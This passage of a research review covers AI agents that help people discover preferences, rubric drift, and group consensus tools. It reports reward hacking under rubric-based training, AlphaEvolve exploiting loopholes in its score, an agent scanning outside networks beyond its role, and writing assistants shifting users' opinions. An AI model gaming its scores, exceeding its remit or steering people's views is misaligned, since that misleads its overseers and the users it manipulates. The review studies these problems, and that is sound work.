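| Llama, unmodified | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama, prompted to help users discover wants | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| CollabLLM (based on Llama) | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Llama, DiscoverLLM | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, unmodified | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, prompted to help users discover wants | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, DiscoverLLM | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

DiscoverLLM beat the best baseline by about 2 to 7 points in five of the six comparisons, all except Llama on news articles. News articles have to follow shared conventions, but DiscoverLLM varied them.

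Kim and colleagues also report conversations up to 40% shorter, but the version of the model with the shortest conversations doesn't always score best on discovery. On stories, the Llama version in the table wrote 10% less than unmodified Llama. A version trained only by imitation wrote 45% less but discovered fewer wants (40.7%).

CollabLLM and the prompted Llama model did badly mainly because they asked questions that the simulated user couldn't answer. That result partly reflects the test's design, since Kim and colleagues wrote the rule that makes open questions fail. Better evidence comes from a test modelled on CollabLLM's own, in which the simulated user knows what it wants. DiscoverLLM's documents were closer to the target there too, scoring 0.274 for similarity, against 0.239 for unmodified Llama and 0.214 for CollabLLM.

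The best version of Qwen switched between offering options and revising a single draft. The imitation-only version tended to offer options at every turn, while unmodified Qwen almost always revised a single draft. In one conversation about a fugitive who is secretly the company's chief executive, the user was vaguely unhappy with the setting and the technology. Unmodified Qwen kept making small edits. DiscoverLLM offered three different directions, which helped the user realise that they wanted a cyberpunk setting and stolen technology.

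In a study, 75 people each wrote a story, poem or essay over at least eight turns with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the unmodified model and 72% for the prompted one. If the groups were equal in size, DiscoverLLM's lead over the unmodified model was one person. However, its users were satisfied sooner, and some said it seemed to anticipate what they were thinking. Others found its options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised". The study didn't include CollabLLM, so it doesn't show whether real people do better with drafts than with questions.

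### Learning enough to have a preference

Sometimes a person has no preference because they don't know the subject. A first-time buyer of hiking boots can give a size and a budget, but has probably never heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread), which affects where they can safely walk. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, use a distinction from economics to describe what such a buyer needs.

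| Type of feature | What the buyer needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | Price |
| Experience | Examples to look at | Sequins or glitter on a garment |
| Credence | An explanation | Viscose or lyocell fabric |

Saracay and colleagues studied 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. All of them asked for examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation, though some may have answered only because the researchers asked them again. People needed help with different features, so an agent can't rely on one fixed list.

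Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark with 100 simulated shoppers each for clothing, films and books. The right item for each shopper is one that a real person bought or rated highly. The agent talks to the shopper for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences they have formed by then. The table shows how often shoppers picked the right item.

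| Model | Clothing | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Learning the shopper's preferences was harder than the search itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it had all the preferences from the start, but 27.6% when it had to learn them by talking to the shopper. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when questions alone could bring out every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations.

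The agents asked many questions and showed examples, but none volunteered technical explanations. Their examples often repeated features the shopper already knew about. When Saracay and colleagues replaced the agents' descriptions with ones that listed every feature, GPT-4.1 mini's average rose from 36% to 46%. A real shopper might not read such a long list, but an agent could pick out two or three unfamiliar features that matter.

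The scores probably exaggerate the problem. Real shoppers may be happy with something similar to the target, but CoShop counts that as a failure. Saracay and colleagues also used purchase histories to infer which features shoppers can't have a preference about until the agent explains them. Some of the results are odd. For all 100 book buyers, the author's name is one of these features.

*AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel agents, reports a similar result with different simulated users. It includes "triggered" preferences; for example, a runner wants carbon-fibre plates in their shoes only after the agent mentions a pair that has them. On shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.80 out of 1 on firm preferences that it could ask about, but 0.23 on triggered ones. The gap was smaller for travel (0.88 against 0.65). Prompting agents to consider their uncertainty before each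 step did not consistently improve results.

### Whether preferences are found or made

The psychological case for preferences that form during questioning is decades older than language models. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews experiments in which two equivalent ways of asking produced opposite answers. In one, which Lichtenstein and Slovic ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, people compared two bets:

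- **Safer bet:** 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and 1 in 12 of losing 24.
- **Riskier bet:** 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and 10 in 12 of losing 5.

On average, both bets win 9 chips:

(11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = 9

(2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9

When people chose between a safer bet and a riskier one with a larger prize, they picked each about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the riskier one higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the riskier one higher. Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the largest prize and don't adjust downwards enough, while people who choose pay more attention to the odds. Economists repeated the experiments with stronger incentives and tighter controls, expecting the effect to disappear, but it persisted.

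The way people are asked about bets can change how they rank them, which suggests that they aren't simply reporting a fixed ranking. *The Construction of Preference*, a 2006 book edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic, describes people forming preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available. A client could therefore choose one of two drafts in a direct comparison and still tell an AI agent that the other is worth more.

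Two recent studies found that people also describe their preferences about AI poorly. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), 50 people ranked urgency as the most important factor in whether they wanted help with an email, but urgency didn't predict their choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 1,396 people's ratings of chatbot replies. Length, formatting and other features the survey didn't ask about were at least as closely related to the ratings as measures of the qualities it did ask about. These people may have had stable preferences but described them badly, as some GATE participants did in their written prompts.

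Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow*, defends stable preferences. He accepts that questions and context matter, but argues that much of the evidence against them only shows how hard people find it to judge an isolated value or a trade-off. Someone may not know whether they would like a "medium" pillow until they lie down on one. He also points out that some of the best-known demonstrations used unusual tasks, such as setting a selling price for a bet, which few people do regularly. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply, objects that his notion of "inherent" preferences is unclear and that preferences can be both constructed and stable.

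Slovic's own review includes some support for the view that preferences are stable. Two later experiments finally eliminated preference reversals by using repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But the participants may have learned to give consistent answers rather than discovered what they had wanted all along.

Both AI studies describe preferences as formed or constructed, but their simulated users fit Simonson's view better. DiscoverLLM's user has a complete tree of wants before the conversation starts, and CoShop's shopper has a target item, so a draft can only reveal what is already there. Neither study tested whether this is true of real people. Researchers could do so by showing randomly chosen first drafts to people who had made the same request. If drafts help create wants rather than only reveal them, the range of things people end up wanting should differ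 depending on which draft they saw first.

### How drafts influence the person who reads them

If a draft helps form a want, the agent that wrote it has partly chosen that want. Kim and colleagues concede that some users have no initial direction, which gives the assistant "greater influence over what intents form". Their simulation leaves this out, because the assistant can only bring up things the user is already disposed to like.

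The reward would also become risky with real users, who have no tree to check against. If developers rewarded an assistant for each definite want a user expressed, it could get a high reward by persuading users to want things.

Experiments on writing show that AI suggestions can change people's opinions as well as their text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions they expressed in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* found a similar shift in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science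 News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people beforehand or telling them about the bias afterwards didn't reduce the shift.

The assistants in these experiments were designed to be one-sided, and the participants probably already had some opinion on the subject. An ordinary first draft is less slanted, but someone with no view about an essay's tone also has less reason to resist the tone of the draft.

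*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how the influence works. People who wrote with an AI assistant stopped searching their own memory for ideas and instead evaluated and built on the assistant's. Something similar happens in design. In an experiment in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), people saw an example and then sketched ideas with AI-generated images, an image search or no help. According to *FocusGen* (2026), AI images made people stick more closely to existing ideas than traditional sources of inspiration did, and led to fewer and less varied ideas.

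A user's approval of a draft is weak evidence that it matches what they would have wanted if they hadn't seen it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write about their political opinions with and without AI. Readers saw the writers as more opinionated and more competent when the text was written with AI, among other differences. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text, even after learning about them. When the researchers trained models to reduce the distortions, users accepted the models' text less often.

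Only some influence is objectionable. Most buyers would be grateful to an agent that changed what they want by explaining lug depth, but not to one that did so by showing only expensive boots and hiding the alternatives. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that no system that structures an interaction is neutral, and that designers are responsible for how preferences form as well as for the outcome. A practical test is whether the person would still hold the preference after learning what the agent left out.

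### Showing contrasting options

The simplest remedy is to show several options that differ obviously. For the essay about a hard lesson, the assistant could write emotional, restrained and humorous versions of the opening paragraph. The user can then react to the differences instead of accepting or rejecting a single draft.

*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends offering diverse options that are easy to tell apart, but not too many, because people have to evaluate each one. It also suggests listing the most likely option first and perhaps selecting it by default. That saves time for people who know what they want, but it could push those who don't towards the agent's guess. A random order with no default would be safer for them.

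The options an assistant offers can still steer people. For example, some people who would choose a small television over a medium one switch to the medium one when a shop adds a large one. An assistant could similarly steer users towards the tone it favours by placing it between two extreme ones, even unintentionally. The options also need to differ from one another, which is difficult for current models to achieve. Kim and colleagues report that their models' options often varied too little to help the user.

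Short samples may influence people less than full drafts. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research in which paragraph-length AI suggestions affected people's opinions more than shorter ones. Kim and colleagues also recommend small steps, because people struggle to move away from a complete, polished result.

An AI that comments on a draft may leave more of the writing to the writer than one that rewrites it. *AnchoredAI* (2025) compared a chat window with AI comments attached to particular passages. People using the comments pasted fewer words, changed less of the document and felt more in control, and their revisions were about as good.

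None of these studies tested whether people would have formed the same wants without the agent. An agent could make this easier to judge by asking users to describe what they want in a few rough words before it shows them anything. A request like "Something about my father, not too sad" is a poor specification for an essay, but the user can compare the finished essay with it.

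## Rubrics that change while people grade

An agent's drafts can also change the standards a person uses to judge them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift. They noticed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps people build automatic checks for a language model's outputs. Developers need such checks because they can't read thousands of outputs themselves, but someone first has to decide what the checks should look for.

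### How EvalGen works

1. The user supplies a prompt, and GPT-4 suggests pass-or-fail criteria for its outputs, such as length or tone. The user can edit, delete or add criteria.
2. GPT-4 writes several possible checks for each criterion. A check is either a short program or an instruction to a model that acts as a judge.
3. While the checks run, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with those marks. It then reports how well the whole set agrees.

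Agreement depends on two figures. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks fail, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that they fail. EvalGen combines the two as a harmonic mean:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

Shankar and colleagues first compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that chooses criteria without asking anyone. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen caught 73% of the bad ones with four checks, and SPADE caught 49% with nine. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones, so the alignment scores were 66% for EvalGen and 54% for SPADE. The two systems tied on medical transcripts.

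### What nine practitioners changed

Shankar and colleagues then watched as nine people who build products with language models used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. Their task was to check a model that picks out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after more grading they required only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Participants also disagreed about hashtags. One didn't want the model to extract "Nike" from "#Nike", while another accepted "Nike" without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hash character and so matched only the second person's grades.

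The researchers describe a "catch-22" in which people need criteria to grade outputs but discover their criteria by grading. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and one of them found rules that weren't in the prompt. Grading first helped, but people who started this way still refined their criteria later. Another participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. A tool that learns from such grades will learn a rule the person no longer believes in.

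Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, because a new model or prompt produces new kinds of output to react to. Their study can't show this, since participants spent forty minutes on an unfamiliar task. Someone who grades their own product's outputs for months might well reach a stable list.

The change from "all" to "most" is more suspect than a new criterion. The two participants may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to fit what the model could do. An agent that updates a rubric should ask why before it relaxes a rule.

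### A short example

Suppose a bakery owner wants an agent to summarise emails from suppliers. They agree on a rubric with three lines, each worth up to 2 points: the summary is true to the email, has fewer than 30 words and covers the main changes.

The first email says that flour will cost 6% more from 1 March unless the bakery signs a one-year contract by 20 February. It also says that deliveries will move from Monday to Tuesday. The agent writes two summaries:

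- **Summary A:** The supplier plans to raise the price of flour by 6% on 1 March and move deliveries from Monday to Tuesday.
- **Summary B:** Sign a one-year contract by 20 February to avoid a 6% rise in the price of flour on 1 March.

Summary A scores higher under the rubric, but the owner prefers B because anyone who read only A would miss the offer. The owner adds a fourth line to the rubric and scores both summaries again.

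| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| True to the email | 2 | 2 |
| Fewer than 30 words | 2 | 2 |
| Covers the main changes | 2 | 1 |
| **First total** | **6 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** |
| New line: states any action needed and its deadline | 0 | 2 |
| **Revised total** | **6 out of 8** | **7 out of 8** |

The deadline was an implicit requirement that neither the owner nor the agent thought of until they saw a summary without it.

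The owner might also decide that a one-day change in deliveries isn't a main change, which would give B full marks. That could be a considered view, or the owner could be making excuses for the summary they like. The agent can find out by adding the delivery change to B and asking the owner whether the longer version is better.

Rewriting a rubric criterion doesn't guarantee that a model judge will grade differently. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment on 1,000 medical conversations in which the researchers reversed the meaning of the criteria, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 17% flipped with Gemma and 32% with LLaMA, two families of open models. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check. Even so, after each revision an agent should regrade a few old outputs and check whether the scores change as expected.

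### Grading the rubric itself

A person can also get feedback on a rubric before using it. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which the user writes criteria and describes three to six levels for each, with suggestions from GPT-4.1. The model then grades the rubric using a second rubric, which covers how well the criteria fit the task, how distinct the levels are and how descriptive the wording is. The user can click on any level of the second rubric to see why their own rubric did or didn't reach it, and can ask for an example of one that would reach it.

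iRULER calculates the overall score from the weight of each criterion, with weights adding up to 100:

score = sum of (weight × level reached) / number of levels

For example, weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25 with levels of 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5 give 280 / 5 = 56. The second rubric has four levels, so even the worst possible rubric scores 25 rather than zero.

Thirty-six people, 12 in each condition, wrote two rubrics from scratch, one for social media advertisements and one for students' speeches.

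| Feedback | Score using the second rubric | Score from a model without it | Helpfulness, −3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general comment and one overall score | 78.4 | 76.8 | 1.7 |
| A score for each criterion, unexplained | 79.7 | 77.4 | 1.1 |
| iRULER | 86.3 | 83.1 | 2.3 |

iRULER's lead in both scores was statistically significant. It made no clear difference to how long people took, or to any one of the three criteria taken separately. Participants found unexplained scores the least helpful.

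Models produced all the quality scores in this experiment, and the first column uses the same rubric that iRULER coached its users to satisfy. Two writing tutors confirmed that the scoring method worked on essays, but nobody confirmed that it worked on rubrics. A well-formed rubric can also measure the wrong things. If its levels had been clearer, the bakery's first rubric might have scored well and still favoured the summary without the deadline.

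A smaller study deals with this better. Six people wrote a rubric, applied it to a piece of writing and then revised the rubric, an average of 1.9 times. By using the rubric, one participant noticed that their "organisation" criterion was also prompting grammar corrections, and decided to limit it to structure. But the work was tiring, and another participant said that judging the rubric and the essay together felt like "my brain was splitting in two".

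### Inferring a rubric from ratings

*GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses experts' ratings of example replies to build a rubric for how human a chatbot sounds, a quality that people recognise easily but struggle to define.

1. Three experts rate replies as fatal (0), poor (1) or good (2). The training set has 50 conversations with four replies each, and includes only conversations where all three experts agreed on every reply.
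2. An agent works out why the experts might have preferred some replies. It drafts one rubric for fatal faults and another for quality.
3. A model judge applies the rubrics, and the agent looks for patterns in its disagreements with the experts.
4. The agent revises the rubrics. Every addition requires a deletion elsewhere, and the agent keeps a change only if it also fixes similar errors in other conversations.
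5. The process stops when the judge agrees with the experts on at least 90% of replies for fatal faults and 85% for quality.

The quality rubric's agreement rose from 65.4% to 86.6% in ten rounds, and the rubric came to include rules that no expert had stated. In one conversation, a user who is cooking and short of time asks a voice assistant for help. The experts preferred a one-sentence answer, but all nine rival methods that Lin and colleagues tested chose a longer one. GrowLoop had learned to judge length by what the user asked for rather than by what was relevant to the topic.

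On new conversations, GrowLoop matched the experts' verdict on 78% of pairs of replies, ties included, compared with 58% for the best rival. On pairs the experts had not tied, its lead was smaller, at 87% to 85%. GrowLoop's own generator, which had used the rubric, produced the new conversations, so they may have favored GrowLoop.

The three tools require very different amounts of human work.

| | What people provide | How much |
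|---|---|---|
| EvalGen | A choice of criteria, and good or bad marks | 16 marks per task in the comparison with SPADE |
| iRULER | Written criteria, levels and weights | About 45 minutes to write, apply and revise rubrics for two pieces |
| GrowLoop | Ratings from three experts | At least 600 ratings to build the rubric and 2,136 to test it |

GrowLoop's total was probably higher still, because the experts agreed on only about half of the replies in the test set, and the training set needed full agreement. That much work makes sense for a company that has to grade a chatbot after every update, but not for a bakery owner. GrowLoop does save some work later, because its agents revise an existing criterion by themselves if it accounts for a new failure. They ask for new human ratings only when the existing criteria don't fully cover the failure. Lin and colleagues have tested only one full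 cycle, so it isn't clear how well the method handles drift.

Inferring criteria from examples is harder for scores than for pass-or-fail checks. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a similar tool called Attune, points out that the criteria must also cover every input and explain what separates one score from the next.

### Requirements that come from failures

Companies that build agents change their criteria in much the same way. For *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 practitioners and found a recurring cycle they call BARD. A team decides roughly what the agent is for, builds it, watches how it behaves and revises the requirements. An agent's output varies from run to run, so the team can't specify it exactly. Over time, the requirements turn into criteria for acceptable behavior.

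People often added criteria after seeing an agent fail. One team reviewed cases where its agent had sounded confident without grounds, added a requirement against this and delayed the release. Another team had told an agent to act as an analyst of computer logs. The agent took the role too literally and began writing scripts to scan outside networks, which nobody had thought to forbid. A team member then proposed rewriting its instructions. One practitioner concluded that defining requirements should be the same as defining the evaluation criteria.

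Not every project goes through this cycle. One participant had worked on a small, well-defined project where the first simple specification was "pretty spot on". The interviews also rely on people's memories, so striking failures may be over-represented.

The measure of success can itself be wrong. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves a program by generating many variations and scoring each one. The user decides how to calculate the score, and AlphaEvolve can't change this method. Bäuerle and colleagues use "intentmaking" to mean discovering and refining one's goal by running experiments.

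Sometimes the score was right but didn't guide the search. One mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few flat slices as possible. The score counted only the slices, so AlphaEvolve couldn't distinguish attempts that missed a few edges from attempts that missed many. The mathematician suggested giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges, but warned that a 99% solution is very different from a complete one. As a compromise, the developers proposed allowing incomplete solutions but heavily penalizing each missed edge.

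At other times the program found a loophole. In one experiment it created a new kind of list and redefined its "length". Bäuerle and colleagues had added a second agent to look for known loopholes before each experiment. It caught many, but new ones kept appearing. One user said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". Users typically ran a short experiment, checked the results, corrected the score and started again. They could often spot a false success from a picture of the result, which is harder to do with a thousand essays.

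### When a model trains on the rubric

A rubric that works well for grading can stop working once a model trains to score highly on it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes. The judge may give credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

Researchers trained a small model to answer medical and science questions while another model graded its answers against a rubric. Three stronger models then checked the grades. When GPT-4o-mini graded the medical answers, the share of newly earned credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

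A better judge couldn't make up for gaps in the rubric. The three strong models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things to include and only 9% for things to avoid. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone.

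*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) puts much of the blame on adding up points. In its experiments, training raised a model's score on detailed medical checklists from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that doctors had written and training hadn't used. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, including one that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in text.

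The bakery's rubric could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the owner adds six easy lines worth 2 points each, such as naming the supplier and giving the date of the email. A summary that leaves out the contract deadline can now score 18 out of 20. One fix is to group related lines and award their points only if the summary satisfies all of them. If the deadline is grouped with truthfulness and the main changes, the same summary loses all 6 points for that group and scores 14.

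In the medical experiments, a version of this method raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering the checklist score. That was still well below the untrained model's 54.1. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training begins, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each step so that the model can't rely on any of them.

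None of these experiments trained an agent on a rubric that it had written with a user. The danger could be greater there, because an agent might tend to propose criteria that its work already meets. The problem can also appear without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a model repeatedly revised essays using feedback from a model judge with a rubric. The judge's scores rose well above those that people gave. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores agreed strongly with people's only on writing conventions. The gap was worse when the writer and the judge shared a conversation history, so an agent that has drafted a rubric with someone should probably leave the grading to a fresh session.

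### Whether human judgements reveal the problem

Human scores revealed the problem in the essay experiment, but its models are old. Most of the newer evidence uses models in place of people. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for example, a model applied the doctors' criteria. GrowLoop has new human ratings, but Lin and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on its rubric, so its 78% agreement might not hold after such training.

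Using models in place of human graders is risky. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also had two models compare answers without a rubric. Both judges preferred the untrained model's answers in medicine. In science, one preferred them in 90% of pairs and the other in 1%, so the choice of judge would have determined whether a team concluded that training had helped.

Human graders can miss the problem too if they use the same rubric. If the bakery owner had scored the two summaries line by line with the first version of the rubric, they would have put A ahead. They noticed the missing deadline because the scores contradicted their preference. People who check an agent's work should say which output they prefer before they see the rubric or the scores. They should do this with examples that the agent hasn't used to improve.

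The bakery owner's standards may also have changed since the last check. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) allows for such changes by having people rate AI-generated research ideas in two waves and using the change in ratings of a control idea to estimate how far standards moved. The owner could do something similar by including last month's pair of summaries among the new ones. If they now prefer A, their standard has changed, and the rubric needs rechecking before anyone blames the agent.

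## One document for several people who disagree

The bakery owner could settle any dispute about the rubric by choosing the summary they preferred. If two people own the bakery and want different things, both can answer every question fully and honestly, and the agent still won't have a decision about what to build, because neither owner can make it alone.

More questions may still reveal that the owners misunderstood each other or would both accept a third option. If the conflict is real, the agent needs a method of combining their answers, and the choice of method partly determines who gets what they want.

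### How the Habermas Machine writes a joint statement

In the best-known experiment on this problem, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues trained a system to write statements that people with opposing political views could endorse (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. The political questions they used included whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16.

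1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short opinion. The members never talk to each other.
2. A language model uses the opinions to write many candidate group statements.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
5. The members rank several statements produced in this way, and the same rule picks a winner from their real votes.
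6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The system writes revised statements based on the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. The members vote again, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

A question takes about 15 minutes. The stopping rule is fixed in advance, at one round of critiques.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the voting in more detail. The system uses predicted votes to narrow 16 candidate statements to one, and does this four times to give the members four statements to rank. Both the predicted vote and the members' vote use the Schulze rule, which compares the candidates in pairs. A candidate that would beat every other one-to-one wins.

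### What the experiments found

The study had 5,734 participants, all in the UK. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one person in each group the mediator. The mediators were trained and could earn a generous bonus, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The comparison left out the critique round, so it tested only the first half of the loop.

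In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have favored the revision only because they saw it last, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revised statements came from a version of the system that hadn't seen the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques above those that didn't.

The researchers measured agreement within a group as the gap between its two sides:

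group agreement = difference between the share who agree and the share who disagree

If four of five members support a policy and one opposes it, the group scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions didn't move closer together. Opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than who writes the statement.

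In a trial with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, agreement rose again, and on five of nine questions there was some evidence that groups moved in the same direction. Views on Brexit didn't change.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with people and a current model. The nearest thing to a technical replication is *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), which rebuilt the system with a small open model and found no clear benefit from more candidates. The system's automatic score was 15.54 with one candidate and 15.55 with 50. This may be weak evidence about the original, whose model for predicting rankings was trained on data from real participants and did better than a larger general-purpose model.

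Experiments with people have since tested AI in live group discussions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups with an AI facilitator sent about 60% more messages agreeing with a candidate choice than groups without one, and were more likely to vote unanimously. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026), a chatbot helped people think through their views before they met. Among 1,173 people in 391 groups, this modestly improved the quality of discussion, especially where members disagreed. An agent could do the same with stakeholders before it starts drafting.

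### Judging values instead of positions

The Habermas Machine starts from each person's position. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) instead ask what people care about when they take a position. Their method, moral graph elicitation, is meant to produce guidance for training AI models. They tried it with 500 Americans on three questions a user might ask a chatbot, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

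1. A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI should respond. If the participant gives a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asks what they have paid attention to in choices of their own.
2. The chatbot turns the answers into a "values card", which the participant can edit. One card might be about helping the girl make her own choice, and another about helping her find people with more life experience.
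3. GPT-4 writes short stories in which someone moves from one value to another. Participants judge whether the person became wiser.
4. If a majority says yes, the system draws an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The arrows form the moral graph.
5. An algorithm ranks the values. It gives a value more credit for beating one that has itself beaten others.

The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. On the abortion question, the value most often expressed by women with relevant experience rose to the top as more people gave their judgements, although nobody had designated these women as experts.

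Some of this agreement may come from the stories. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write them to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. A fairer test would also show participants an equally persuasive story about the reverse change.

The method still requires choosing between people. Majorities decide where the arrows go, and the researchers left a conflict out of the graph when no other value could reconcile the two conflicting ones (about 4% of the time). They also say the method isn't suited to disputes in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Many disputes over requirements are like this, for example when two departments want the same budget.

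### Software agents that negotiate

One person may want software to be fast while another wants it to check everything carefully. *QUARE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives each of five such qualities its own agent: safety, efficiency, sustainability, trustworthiness (security and privacy) and responsibility (ethics and regulation). All five agents run on the same model, GPT-4o mini, with different instructions.

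Each agent reads a short project description and writes requirements from its own point of view. A coordinator then looks for pairs of requirements with similar meanings, and a language model labels each pair as redundant, competing for a limited resource or logically incompatible. For each conflict, one agent proposes a solution, the others criticise it and the proposal is revised, for up to three rounds. If that fails, the system chooses the requirement r with the highest weighted score:

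score(r) = w₁ × Q₁(r) + … + w₅ × Q₅(r)

Q is how well the requirement serves each quality, and w is that quality's weight. The weights are equal unless the project sets others. The system records the conflict and each side's reasons.

One test project was a self-driving car that combines data from several sensors. The safety agent allowed up to 500 milliseconds for this, to leave time for thorough checks, while the efficiency agent allowed only 30. The limits are compatible, since a system that finishes in 30 milliseconds meets both, but the reasons behind them conflict because the thorough checks take longer than that. After three rounds, the agents settled on a fast process for at least 99% of cases and a slower check that runs separately when something looks wrong. Cheng and colleagues present this as satisfying both sides, but the safety agent gave something up, because a fault that doesn't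 look unusual may never get the thorough check.

They compared QUARE with rebuilt versions of two earlier systems, MARE and iReDev, on five projects.

| | MARE | iReDev | QUARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements per project | 24.4 | 28.1 | 35.0 |
| Detected conflicts resolved | 66.7% | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| Meaning preserved | 89.0% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| Relevant clauses of standards covered | 47.6% | 47.8% | 98.2% |

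QUARE's resolution rate is low partly because it found 3.2 times as many conflicts as MARE. For every 100 conflicts that MARE found, it resolved about 67, while QUARE found about 320 and resolved 80. QUARE therefore resolved slightly more by negotiation, but left about 240 to be settled using the weights. Equal weights treat safety and energy use as equally important, which few carmakers would accept.

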